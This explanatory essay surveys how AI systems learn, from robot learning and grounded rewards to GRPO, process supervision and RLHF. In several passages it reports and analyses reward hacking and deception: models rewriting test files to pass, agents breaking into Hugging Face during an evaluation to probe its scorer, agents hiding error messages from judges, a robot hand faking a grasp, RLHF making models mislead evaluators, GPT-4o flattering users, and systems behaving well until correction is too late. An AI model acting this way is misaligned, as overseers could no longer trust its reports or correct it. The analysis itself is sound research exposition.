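Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. They compared it with Octo, which they had trained to imitate the Droid operators. Other researchers had already pretrained Octo on more than a million robot recordings. Each success rate below is an average over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

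| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 apparently did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, perhaps because there were few trials. Chance is less likely to explain the large gaps between the systems. More video was evidently not enough by itself, because a system built on Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, never picked up and placed anything after training on Droid. However, that system took four minutes to plan each action and considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2.

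V-JEPA 2 also had help from people. The system had to work out from the picture which way the arm would move, but the picture didn't always show enough to determine this because the robot's base was often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Prediction errors also grow over longer sequences of actions, so for the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the robot's grip and one with it near its destination.

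### Copying people and practising in simulation

Many robots learn actions more directly, by copying human operators. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its developers train it on recordings of people doing tasks with a remote-controlled robot. These recordings are expensive because each hour takes an hour of somebody's work. Copying also limits the robot's skill to that of the operators, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes. Small mistakes can compound, too. If the robot grips a shirt slightly too far to the left, the cloth may fold in a way that no operator had to deal with, so the robot has no example to follow.

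Practice in a simulator is much cheaper than practice in the real world, because thousands of simulated robots can train at once and a dropped cup doesn't break anything real. But a simulator is a program, so by the data processing inequality, practising in it cannot reveal anything about the real world that its makers did not build in. Suppose a robot moving at one metre per second locks its wheels 10 cm from a patient's bed. If the simulator uses a coefficient of friction of 0.6, the robot slides 8.5 cm and stops in time. If the real floor is wet and the coefficient is 0.3, it slides 17 cm and hits the bed.

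Developers can vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random, so that the robot learns movements that work under many conditions. This helps if the real conditions fall within the range they chose and the simulator includes the effects that matter. Cloth, liquids and bending cardboard are hard to simulate well. Training for a high score can also produce movements that succeed only because of an error in the simulator, which is another case of over-optimisation.

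### Correction from the robot's own trials

Real attempts can reveal what the simulator gets wrong and what the operators never showed. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its model π\*0.6 partly on such attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). Training began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, followed by demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then attempted the task itself. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an operator took over to correct a mistake.

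A second network, the *value function*, learned to predict from the camera images how many steps remained until success, with a heavy penalty for attempts that would fail. Its predictions gave each action an *advantage*, which in the case of a successful attempt amounts to

advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

Suppose the value function predicts that finishing a shirt will take 100 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 30 more. The advantage is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, so the robot has done better than predicted. If the second prediction had been 70 steps, the advantage would be −20, perhaps because the robot had dropped a sleeve.

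The researchers labelled each action positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. They always labelled an operator's corrections positive, which assumes that the operator was right. They trained the robot's model on all the actions, with these labels as an extra input, so the model could learn from failed attempts as well as good ones. When the robot was operating, they set the label to positive.

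The robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections from operators. Their success rate rose above 90% after the first round, and the number of items they folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. For assembling cardboard boxes, they made 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output per hour fell after the first round but doubled by the end of the second. For making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.

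In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier model often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company's own raters judged success, and the comparisons cover a few tasks on one kind of robot. Still, the earlier model had already learned from demonstrations, so the robots' own attempts must have added something that the demonstrations had not. Operators could take over to correct large mistakes, but this did little for speed because it disrupted the robot's work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's next model.

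Starting from demonstrations probably saves a lot of trial and error. An earlier system, QT-Opt, learned to grasp objects from over 580,000 real attempts. π\*0.6 made 600 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with a limit of 200 seconds each, so they took at most about 33 hours of robot time. But people still had to judge the attempts, correct the robot and set up each new trial, and the robot mostly tried small variations on what it could already do.

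Trying something very different can be dangerous. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) gives the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad's example of an AI learning to steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where one error could melt the beam pipe. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, recommended using it where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them to avoid large ones. An assistant that chose painkillers could not safely try doses at random, but it could help compare two treatments that doctors already considered equally good.

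The robots in these experiments also lacked a sense of touch. They received images from three cameras and the positions of their joints and grippers, but no direct measurement of force. A gentle grip and a tight one can look the same on camera. Joint positions may give an indirect clue, since an arm that stops short of its target position has probably met resistance. That might be enough for handling a cardboard box, but it is a poor way to detect a patient tensing.

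### Does intelligence need a body?

Supporters of *embodied cognition* argue that an intelligent system must interact with the physical world, partly because its symbols would otherwise have no meaning. The title of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) suggests that the question is still open for the newest systems. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept that symbols need a consistent connection to something outside themselves, but deny that this requires a body. They define a body as a spatial presence in the physical world.

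On one account, a system is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Prediction needs no grounding on this account, since language models predict text from statistical patterns. Motivation requires some states to be better than others, and that ranking has to come from outside the symbols. To understand causes, a system must act and see what changes, and to learn from experience it needs feedback on which results were good. A program can do all of this in a digital environment with consistent rules.

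Their main example is a language model that tries to earn money on the internet. It writes and sells software, tracks which products bring in the most and changes its plans accordingly. A cooperative person transfers money for it and gets it past checks that block automated visitors. The example supports the claim that the system needs no body of its own. It is weaker evidence that a system could do without any body at all, because the model relies on its human helper whenever it has to deal with the physical world.

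Ma and Narayanan also overstate the need for interaction when they call it the critical component for learning causes. A system that reads about the nurse and the master switch can learn what darkness does without touching a lamp. They themselves cite models that learned physical concepts such as gravity from images alone as evidence that physical intuition does not require a body, though they concede that a body makes such learning far more efficient and may be the only practical route to it. They also regard physical intuition as unnecessary for intelligence. This follows from their definition of intelligence, but it would not persuade someone who counts catching a falling patient as intelligent behaviour.

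The dispute is easier to judge if we separate having a body, choosing actions and learning from the results.

| Learner | Has a body | Chooses actions | Learns from their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on one child's video | No | No | No |
| Passenger kitten | Yes | Head and eyes only | Perhaps, for head and eyes |
| V-JEPA 2 controlling an arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| π\*0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
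| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Yes, about chess |

V-JEPA 2 uses feedback to choose its robot arm's next movement, but the model does not change when the arm drops a cup. AlphaZero learned from the results of its chess games without a body, but those results taught it only about chess. Ma and Narayanan's software seller would likewise learn only about websites and customers from website feedback.

The pain-relief assistant can learn whether its advice worked only if someone records how the patient felt an hour later. A nurse can give the drugs it recommends, so it doesn't need a robot arm, and having one would not make up for a missing record.

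## Outcomes that can be checked

A clinician who rates an AI assistant's advice must do so before anyone knows whether it worked. A record of how the patient felt an hour later doesn't depend on the clinician's foresight, but someone has to wait and measure it. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a result in seconds, and developers now train models on millions of such checks.

### Rewards from consequences

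Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), want to extend this approach well beyond mathematics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they call the usual practice *human prejudgement*. For example, an expert judges a health assistant's advice, and the assistant's reward depends on that judgement, not on what then happens to the patient. An assistant trained this way cannot get far beyond what the expert can recognise as good. If it proposes a treatment that would work but that the expert considers foolish, training makes it less likely to propose that treatment again.

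"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of an AI system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. Agreeing more closely with the experts would only have strengthened the error. People got past such explanations by making predictions and seeing them fail.

Silver and Sutton's alternative is a *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from what the action caused. The reward for an assistant that teaches Spanish could come from the student's exam results, and the reward for one that works on global warming could come from carbon dioxide measurements. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. The person with the headache reports a consequence because she answers after taking the medicine, whereas the expert's rating is a forecast.

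One of their examples, rewarding a search for stronger materials with measurements from a simulator, fits the idea poorly. Like the robot's simulated floor, the simulator contains only what its makers built in, so its results for a new material still come from people's prior judgement.

An AI system that pursues one fixed measurement would be of little use to people who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose computing the reward with a neural network that takes the user's conversation and the measurements as input. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one reward. She would occasionally report how satisfied she is, and training would adjust the network so that its rewards lead to more satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton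 only sketch this method and report no experiment with it.

### Why a measured consequence is still a proxy

Grounding a reward in real consequences removes the expert's prejudices from it, but the reward can still be over-optimised. Heart rate, sleep and steps are only proxies for fitness, so an assistant rewarded for improving them could nag the user to walk on an injured ankle. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could drill old papers until the student passes but still can't order lunch in Spanish.

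Letting a network choose among the measurements may not solve this. Even if it can combine a hundred of them in any proportion, it can only choose among bad results if every combination leads to one when pursued hard enough. The user's satisfaction is also a proxy, and an assistant can raise it by flattering her or keeping bad news from her.

Silver and Sutton reply that the reward doesn't have to be right the first time. People set goals for one another and change them when they notice somebody exploiting them. The reward network could likewise adjust the reward when people show signs of concern, so that a system told to make paperclips would get a different goal long before it used up the Earth's resources. They concede that this isn't guaranteed to work. They also expect the physical world to slow progress, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials that take time.

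The reply is convincing for errors that people notice in time and can undo. If the pain-relief assistant started recommending beta blockers to everyone, a pharmacist would probably notice within days, and the developers could change the reward. The reply is much less convincing for a system that plans well enough to foresee the correction. Such a system could behave well until people could no longer change its reward, and any later correction would come too late for anything irreversible. Rewarding only what happens within the next hour would remove much of the incentive for such plans, but it would also give up the long-term goals that Silver and Sutton count among the main attractions of their approach. Success in correcting today's systems by trial and error is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on far more capable ones.

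### What a pass establishes

Developers often call a reward verifiable without saying what passing the check verifies, which varies a good deal between checkers.

| Checker | A pass establishes that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Stored answer | the final answer matches the stored one | whether the reasoning is sound and the stored answer right |
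| Program tests | the program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | what it does on other inputs |
| Physical experiment | the instrument recorded this result on this occasion | what caused the result and whether it would happen again |

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, can check every step. Unless Lean itself has a bug, a proof that passes holds for every case the statement covers, even if there are infinitely many. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton describe, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof assistant. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

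When a model's answer is checked against a stored one, a match is weaker evidence that the model can solve the question if the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the answers are yes or no, it will get about 60 right, about 40 of them by luck. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, guessing on the other 80 will usually add nothing.

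Tests of a program cover only the inputs somebody thought of. A dose calculator could pass fifty tests based on adult patients and still recommend ten times the safe amount for a newborn.

An experiment is the only checker in the table that can show that people's beliefs about the physical world are wrong. But a single success is weak evidence of what caused it. Suppose 70 in 100 headaches would ease within two hours without treatment, and a drug raises this to 80. Most patients who feel better after taking it would have felt better without it. A trial would need roughly 300 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and even then it would measure only the average effect across patients.

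### One group of eight attempts

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses these checks to train a language model. Developers start with a large set of questions, each with a stored answer or a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program then finds the final answer, which the model has to put in a fixed place such as a box, and scores the attempt. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the simplest scoring rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

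Training has to convert the scores into changes to the model. The usual method, which *APR* (2026) calls the current mainstream, is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference:

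√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.43

Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes the words in correct attempts more likely and those in incorrect attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Two safeguards keep one group from changing the model too much. Changing a word's probability beyond a set ratio earns no further credit, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The model then attempts other questions, and the cycle repeats.

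Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct attempt includes a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake too.

Rare results get more weight. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if seven are correct, the single failure gets −2.65. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that updates on hard questions are therefore noisy, because they depend on one or two attempts that happened to succeed. If one of those attempts reached the right answer because two mistakes cancelled out, training strongly reinforces both mistakes.

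### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group's scores do not change the model. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens when all eight succeed, as *F-GRPO* (2026) notes. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will have no successes in about 92% of its groups of eight, so the scores from most of its attempts at that problem do not change it.

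One remedy is to keep generating attempts until the group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts this takes on average for a model whose chance of success is *p*:

expected attempts = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

Getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of three attempts at a 50% success rate, about ten at 10%, and about a hundred at 1%. *GDEPO* (2026) uses a version of this repeated sampling for formal proofs. Lean scores each proof +1 or −1, and if none passes, the model retries the theorem until one does or it reaches a set limit. Resampling doesn't help if the model has no chance of finding a proof.

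*NGRPO* (2025) objects that discarding groups in which every attempt is wrong wastes data. The objection is fair, because eight failures rule out eight answers. GRPO ignores this information only because it compares attempts with one another. But when a problem has endless possible wrong answers, ruling out eight does little to locate the right one.

GRPO also relies on comparing several attempts from the same starting point. A model can attempt one algebra problem eight times this way, but a patient with a headache can't take eight different drugs without the earlier ones affecting the later results. Comparing eight different patients would mix up the effects of the drugs with the differences between the patients, so the pain-relief assistant would need many more cases, preferably with the drugs assigned by coin toss, as with the lamps.

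### DeepSeek-R1 and the state of the method

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way without first giving it worked solutions to learn from, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format.

The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly stopped partway, wrote "wait" and went back over its work, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. It is a separate question whether training taught it these habits or drew them out of what it had learned from text.

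The solutions were often hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. The rewards had not discouraged this, because the program checked only the final answer and the layout. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics benchmark, according to Nature Asia, but had not yet improved much on some tasks, including some in software engineering.

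DeepSeek used learned reward models, which imitate people's judgements, for tasks without checkable answers. It did not use them for mathematics and code because it had found that models learn to exploit such reward models in large-scale training. Even in R1's general training, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

In 2026, verifiable rewards still work best in mathematics and code. Yang, Fu and colleagues survey attempts to extend them to other areas in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). They find that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated agent tasks often have several good outcomes that no simple rule can score. They also point out that people remain involved when a program does the scoring, because somebody supplied the stored answers or the tests.

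Some researchers have trained models without stored answers by rewarding attempts that agree with each other. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and two of eight attempts reach it, while five arrive at 15 and one at 9. Rewarding the majority gives the five attempts at 15 an advantage of +0.77 and the two correct ones −1.29, so training makes 15 a more likely answer. When the majority is usually right, this method can make a model more consistent. But the reward comes entirely from the model's own output, so by the data processing inequality it adds no information about the correct answer. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a reward becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

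### Rewarding the result or each step

A final answer shows whether an attempt succeeded but not where a failed one went wrong. Researchers call training on final results *outcome supervision* and training on the correctness of each step *process supervision*. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies the choice between the two mathematically, starting from a factory that makes semiconductor wafers in many stages and tests them only at the end.

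Each stage partly blurs the difference between good and bad work at the stages before it. If the fraction of the difference that survives a stage is η, then the final test's information about stage *t* of *H* shrinks in proportion to

η^(H − t)

When η is 0.85, about 4% remains after 20 stages and 0.03% after 50, so the number of wafers needed to evaluate an early stage grows exponentially with the number of stages after it.

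In one of Emadi's examples, with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers, the final test can evaluate only about the last 47 stages when η is 0.85. When η is 0.90, it could evaluate about 72 stages, more than the factory has, so no other check is needed. For language models, the blurring comes partly from random word choice, because a good step and a bad one can each lead to many different continuations.

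More attempts at the same question add limited information because the attempts resemble each other. If their results have a correlation of 0.25, even a thousand attempts provide no more information than four independent ones.

R1-Zero nevertheless learned to write very long solutions from rewards given at the end. This is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns how hard it is to judge a particular early step, because training can make whole successful solutions more likely without identifying the steps that made them succeed. The model's habit of going back over its work rescues some attempts that began badly, but when this happens often, the final answer is even weaker evidence of whether the early steps were good.

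Rewarding each correct step can give a high score to a model that gets most proofs wrong. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. A reward that adds up the correct steps will average 99 out of 100. But one false step invalidates a proof, and the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually changing to a reward for getting every step right.

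Someone or something also has to judge the steps. Experts are expensive, and the model being trained may exploit a learned judge, as DeepSeek feared. If the judge rewards steps that look like a human solution, it also steers the model towards human patterns of reasoning. DeepSeek left worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training partly because it suspected that these patterns would limit what the model could discover. Proof assistants avoid the expense and the bias because they check each inference exactly, but a valid step may still not help complete the proof.

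Treating a patient over several days also involves a long chain of decisions, and her pain on Friday is weak evidence of whether Monday's dose was right. If nurses record her pain every four hours, the assistant gets intermediate results, and nobody has to judge its reasoning. Emadi finds that evenly spaced checks are best when every stage degrades the signal equally, and that checks should be closer together where the signal degrades faster. On a ward, that might mean nurses ask about pain more often in the hours after a change of drug.

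### When the checker is wrong

These calculations assume that a correct attempt passes and an incorrect one fails. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI programming, contains 500 problems from real software projects and uses tests to check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

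The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models failed, and bad tests cause some failures. But those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model might pass by remembering the solution. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

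A flawed test does more damage in training than in measurement. If the test wrongly rejects one of the two correct attempts in the group of eight, the accepted attempt gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts. Training then makes a correct solution less likely. If the accepted attempt passed because it happened to use a function name required by the test but missing from the instructions, the model learns to guess names.

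Tests can also let bad work through, and a model under pressure to pass has an incentive to find out how. If it can edit the test file, it may be able to replace the tests with a line that always reports success. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August report that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows that capable agents may treat the scorer as part of the problem to be solved, but because it happened in an evaluation, it doesn't show how often models exploit their tests during training.

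It is much harder to get a wrong proof past a proof assistant, but the assistant can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody formalising it mistakenly limits the statement to even numbers greater than 2 and less than 4. There are none, so the statement is true, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A model rewarded for accepted proofs would receive full reward without learning anything about primes. Most readers would spot this mistake, but an error in a chain of definitions could be much harder to find.

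In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. To check a manuscript without a formal proof, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument. If Lean has accepted a proof, she can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claim. This is usually far less work, but it still requires someone who understands what the claim is supposed to mean.

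## Human judgement and reward models

People can often tell whether a reply to a frightened patient was kind, or which of two summaries of her notes is clearer, but no stored answer or proof assistant can settle such questions. Training may take millions of rewards, however, far more than people could supply one by one. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores the assistant's outputs in place of people. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

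### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a robot and chose the better clip in each pair. One network learned to give the clips scores that predicted these choices, while another learned to move the robot in ways that scored well. It is not at all clear how to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but after 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

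With a language model, the person reads two responses to the same request, A and B. The reward model gives each response a score, *r*, and treats the choice as a matter of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, using the same logarithmic penalty used to train language models to predict words. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

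If 75 people in 100 prefer A to B, the odds are three to one, so the difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The scores could be 1.1 for A and 0 for B, or 101.1 and 100. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so it doesn't change the predictions.

The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the score differences add up to ln 9, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. People who attend to tone in one pair and accuracy in another may not choose this way, in which case no set of scores will fit all their choices.

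Developers can use a reward model to train the assistant with GRPO or a similar method. They can also leave the assistant as it is, have it write *n* responses to each request and keep the one the reward model scores highest, which is called *best-of-n* sampling.

### What a choice does not reveal

Comparisons cannot show whether either response is any good, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If three quarters of clinicians prefer a double dose to a tenfold dose, the scores differ by 1.1, the same gap as for two excellent treatments with the same split. Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to average zero because the comparisons did not determine the scale's zero point.

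For language models, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score of −14.5 means something only beside the scores of other responses to that prompt. This does no harm in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same prompt, but it matters if the pain-relief assistant has to decide whether its best idea is good enough to use. One way around this is to include "call the doctor" among the responses that people compare.

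The scores also don't separate how much a difference matters from how many people notice it. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply that spells "ibuprofen" correctly, so the formula gives it a much higher score, although little is at stake. If only a specialist would notice that one of two replies gives a dangerous dose, other judges may split evenly, and the two scores will then be nearly equal.

Assumptions about mistakes also change the scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for slips even when the better clip is obvious. On that assumption, 10 of the 100 people above chose at random and split five to five. The other 90 split 70 to 20, so the difference in scores rises from 1.1 to ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

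Asking people for scores would avoid some of these problems, but they find it harder to score consistently than to compare. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from the true scores, whose scale varied a lot.

### Few judges who often disagree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare model responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (2021), about a system that answers questions by searching the web, reports that five of its 56 contractors supplied about half the data and that each comparison took about ten minutes. In both projects, two contractors who judged the same pair of responses agreed about 73% of the time.

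A developer can't tell from that agreement rate alone whether contractors disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things. Suppose every pair has a better response, and each contractor independently picks it 84% of the time. Two contractors will agree on about 73% of pairs, and a majority vote of three will be right on about 93%. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 45 pairs in 100, and people split evenly on the other 55 because they want different things. Two contractors will again agree about 73% of the time, but the majority vote on those 55 pairs will depend only on who was asked.

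Instructions also affect which response people choose. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when comparing responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The same person could therefore choose a different response from the same pair when the instructions changed, without having changed her mind about either response.

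OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the first group's tastes by hiring a second group who had produced no training data. These people agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the first group, but they came from the same hiring companies. More recent datasets draw on far more people. The one Wang and colleagues used contains written feedback from over 7,000 people in more than 80 regions. A larger crowd reduces random error and the influence of individual tastes, but it will not identify a dangerous dose if hardly anyone in it has the training to recognise one.

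### What the judge did not see

People can also judge well and still reward the wrong thing when they see only part of what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which was an easy repair but depended on somebody noticing the problem.

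The video was ambiguous in the same way as a sensor reading, but when a person is the judge, the reward also depends on her guess about what she can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this mathematically. In one of its examples, an agent installs software and a person judges the agent's work from a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so no errors appear in the log if the installation fails.

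A hypothetical example shows how this affects training. Suppose a working installation is worth +1, a botched one −5 and leaving the computer alone 0, and an attempt works half the time. An attempt is then worth −2 on average, so the agent should leave the computer alone. But if the agent discards the error messages, a botched attempt leaves an empty log, just as doing nothing does. If the judge thinks that one empty log in ten hides a failure, she gives every empty log −0.5.

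| Agent's policy | True average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attempt it and show errors | −2 | −2 |
| Attempt it and hide errors | −2 | +0.25 |

Training on the judge's scores favours the agent that hides its errors. A more suspicious judge would not solve this, because the honest agent that did nothing also leaves an empty log and would lose the same points.

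Agents can also err in the other direction. If a judge distrusts short logs, an agent can raise its score by printing pages of detail about work that was already fine, even if this slows the work down. The paper calls the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and proves conditions under which training on such feedback produces at least one of them.

If developers knew what the judge believed, they could correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the idea that people judge behaviour by its features. A judge's score is then a sum over features:

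score = sum of (how much of the feature she believes is present × how much she values it)

Suppose a clinician scores treatments on points of pain relief and points of drowsiness. She gives a treatment 5 when she believes the patient got 3 points of relief and 1 of drowsiness, and 1 when she believes another patient got 1 of each. These scores imply that she values each point of relief at 2 and each point of drowsiness at −1. A third patient lies very still, so she assumes 3 points of relief and no drowsiness, and scores the treatment 6. In fact it only sedated him, causing 3 points of drowsiness and no relief. Ordinary training would still score the treatment 6. A developer who knew about her mistaken belief would attribute the 6 to the relief she assumed, and score the treatment −3.

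This would fail if the clinician believed that relief and drowsiness always rose together in the same proportion, because her scores would reveal only the value of the combination. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across all the cases to cover every combination of features that can occur.

The harder part is finding out what the clinician believed and what really happened to the patient, both of which the correction needs as inputs. Lang and Forré suggest looking for both in the internal states of large pretrained models, but they call this idea preliminary and do not test it. To learn that the drug had only sedated the patient, somebody would have to extract information that the system has and the judge lacks, which is the problem the guarded diamond was meant to illustrate.

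### Wrong answers that convince, and answers that please

Judges who can see everything can still be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a study with 150 hours of human evaluation. The researchers compared people's verdicts on a model's work in question answering and programming with the known correct answers, before and after RLHF. According to Lang and Forré's summary, people with limited time or expertise came to believe that the models performed better than they did. The training used widely accepted rewards and was not designed to produce deception.

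Approval can rise this way without the answers improving. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and judges accept 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. If training makes the wrong answers more plausible, so that judges accept 30 of them, approval goes from 65 to 75 while the number of correct answers stays at 50. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes the process as adverse selection. Training discourages the misrepresentations that judges catch and reinforces those they miss, so over time the remaining ones get harder to catch.

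Answers that look right to human judges often are right, so rewarding them often makes the model better. This explains why RLHF has produced useful assistants. But appearance is least reliable for the hardest questions, where judges have the most trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. A partial remedy is to collect judgements only on cases that people can check and hope that what the model learns carries over to the others.

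For some requests, human ratings can reward a bad answer even when nothing in it is false. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its usual evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some of its testers had felt that something was off.

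A thumbs-up records that a reply pleased someone when she read it. Benefit often comes later, and sometimes from a reply she didn't like. A patient may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that says she can skip her painful physiotherapy, and be worse off in a month. Asking her again after a month would be better, but fewer people would answer, and it would be hard to tell which of many replies had made the difference. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI added feedback from a very large number of people and got a worse model, though it changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings.

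### Measuring over-optimisation

Even if people's judgements were perfect, a reward model would imitate them imperfectly, and training would exploit the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller *proxy* models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

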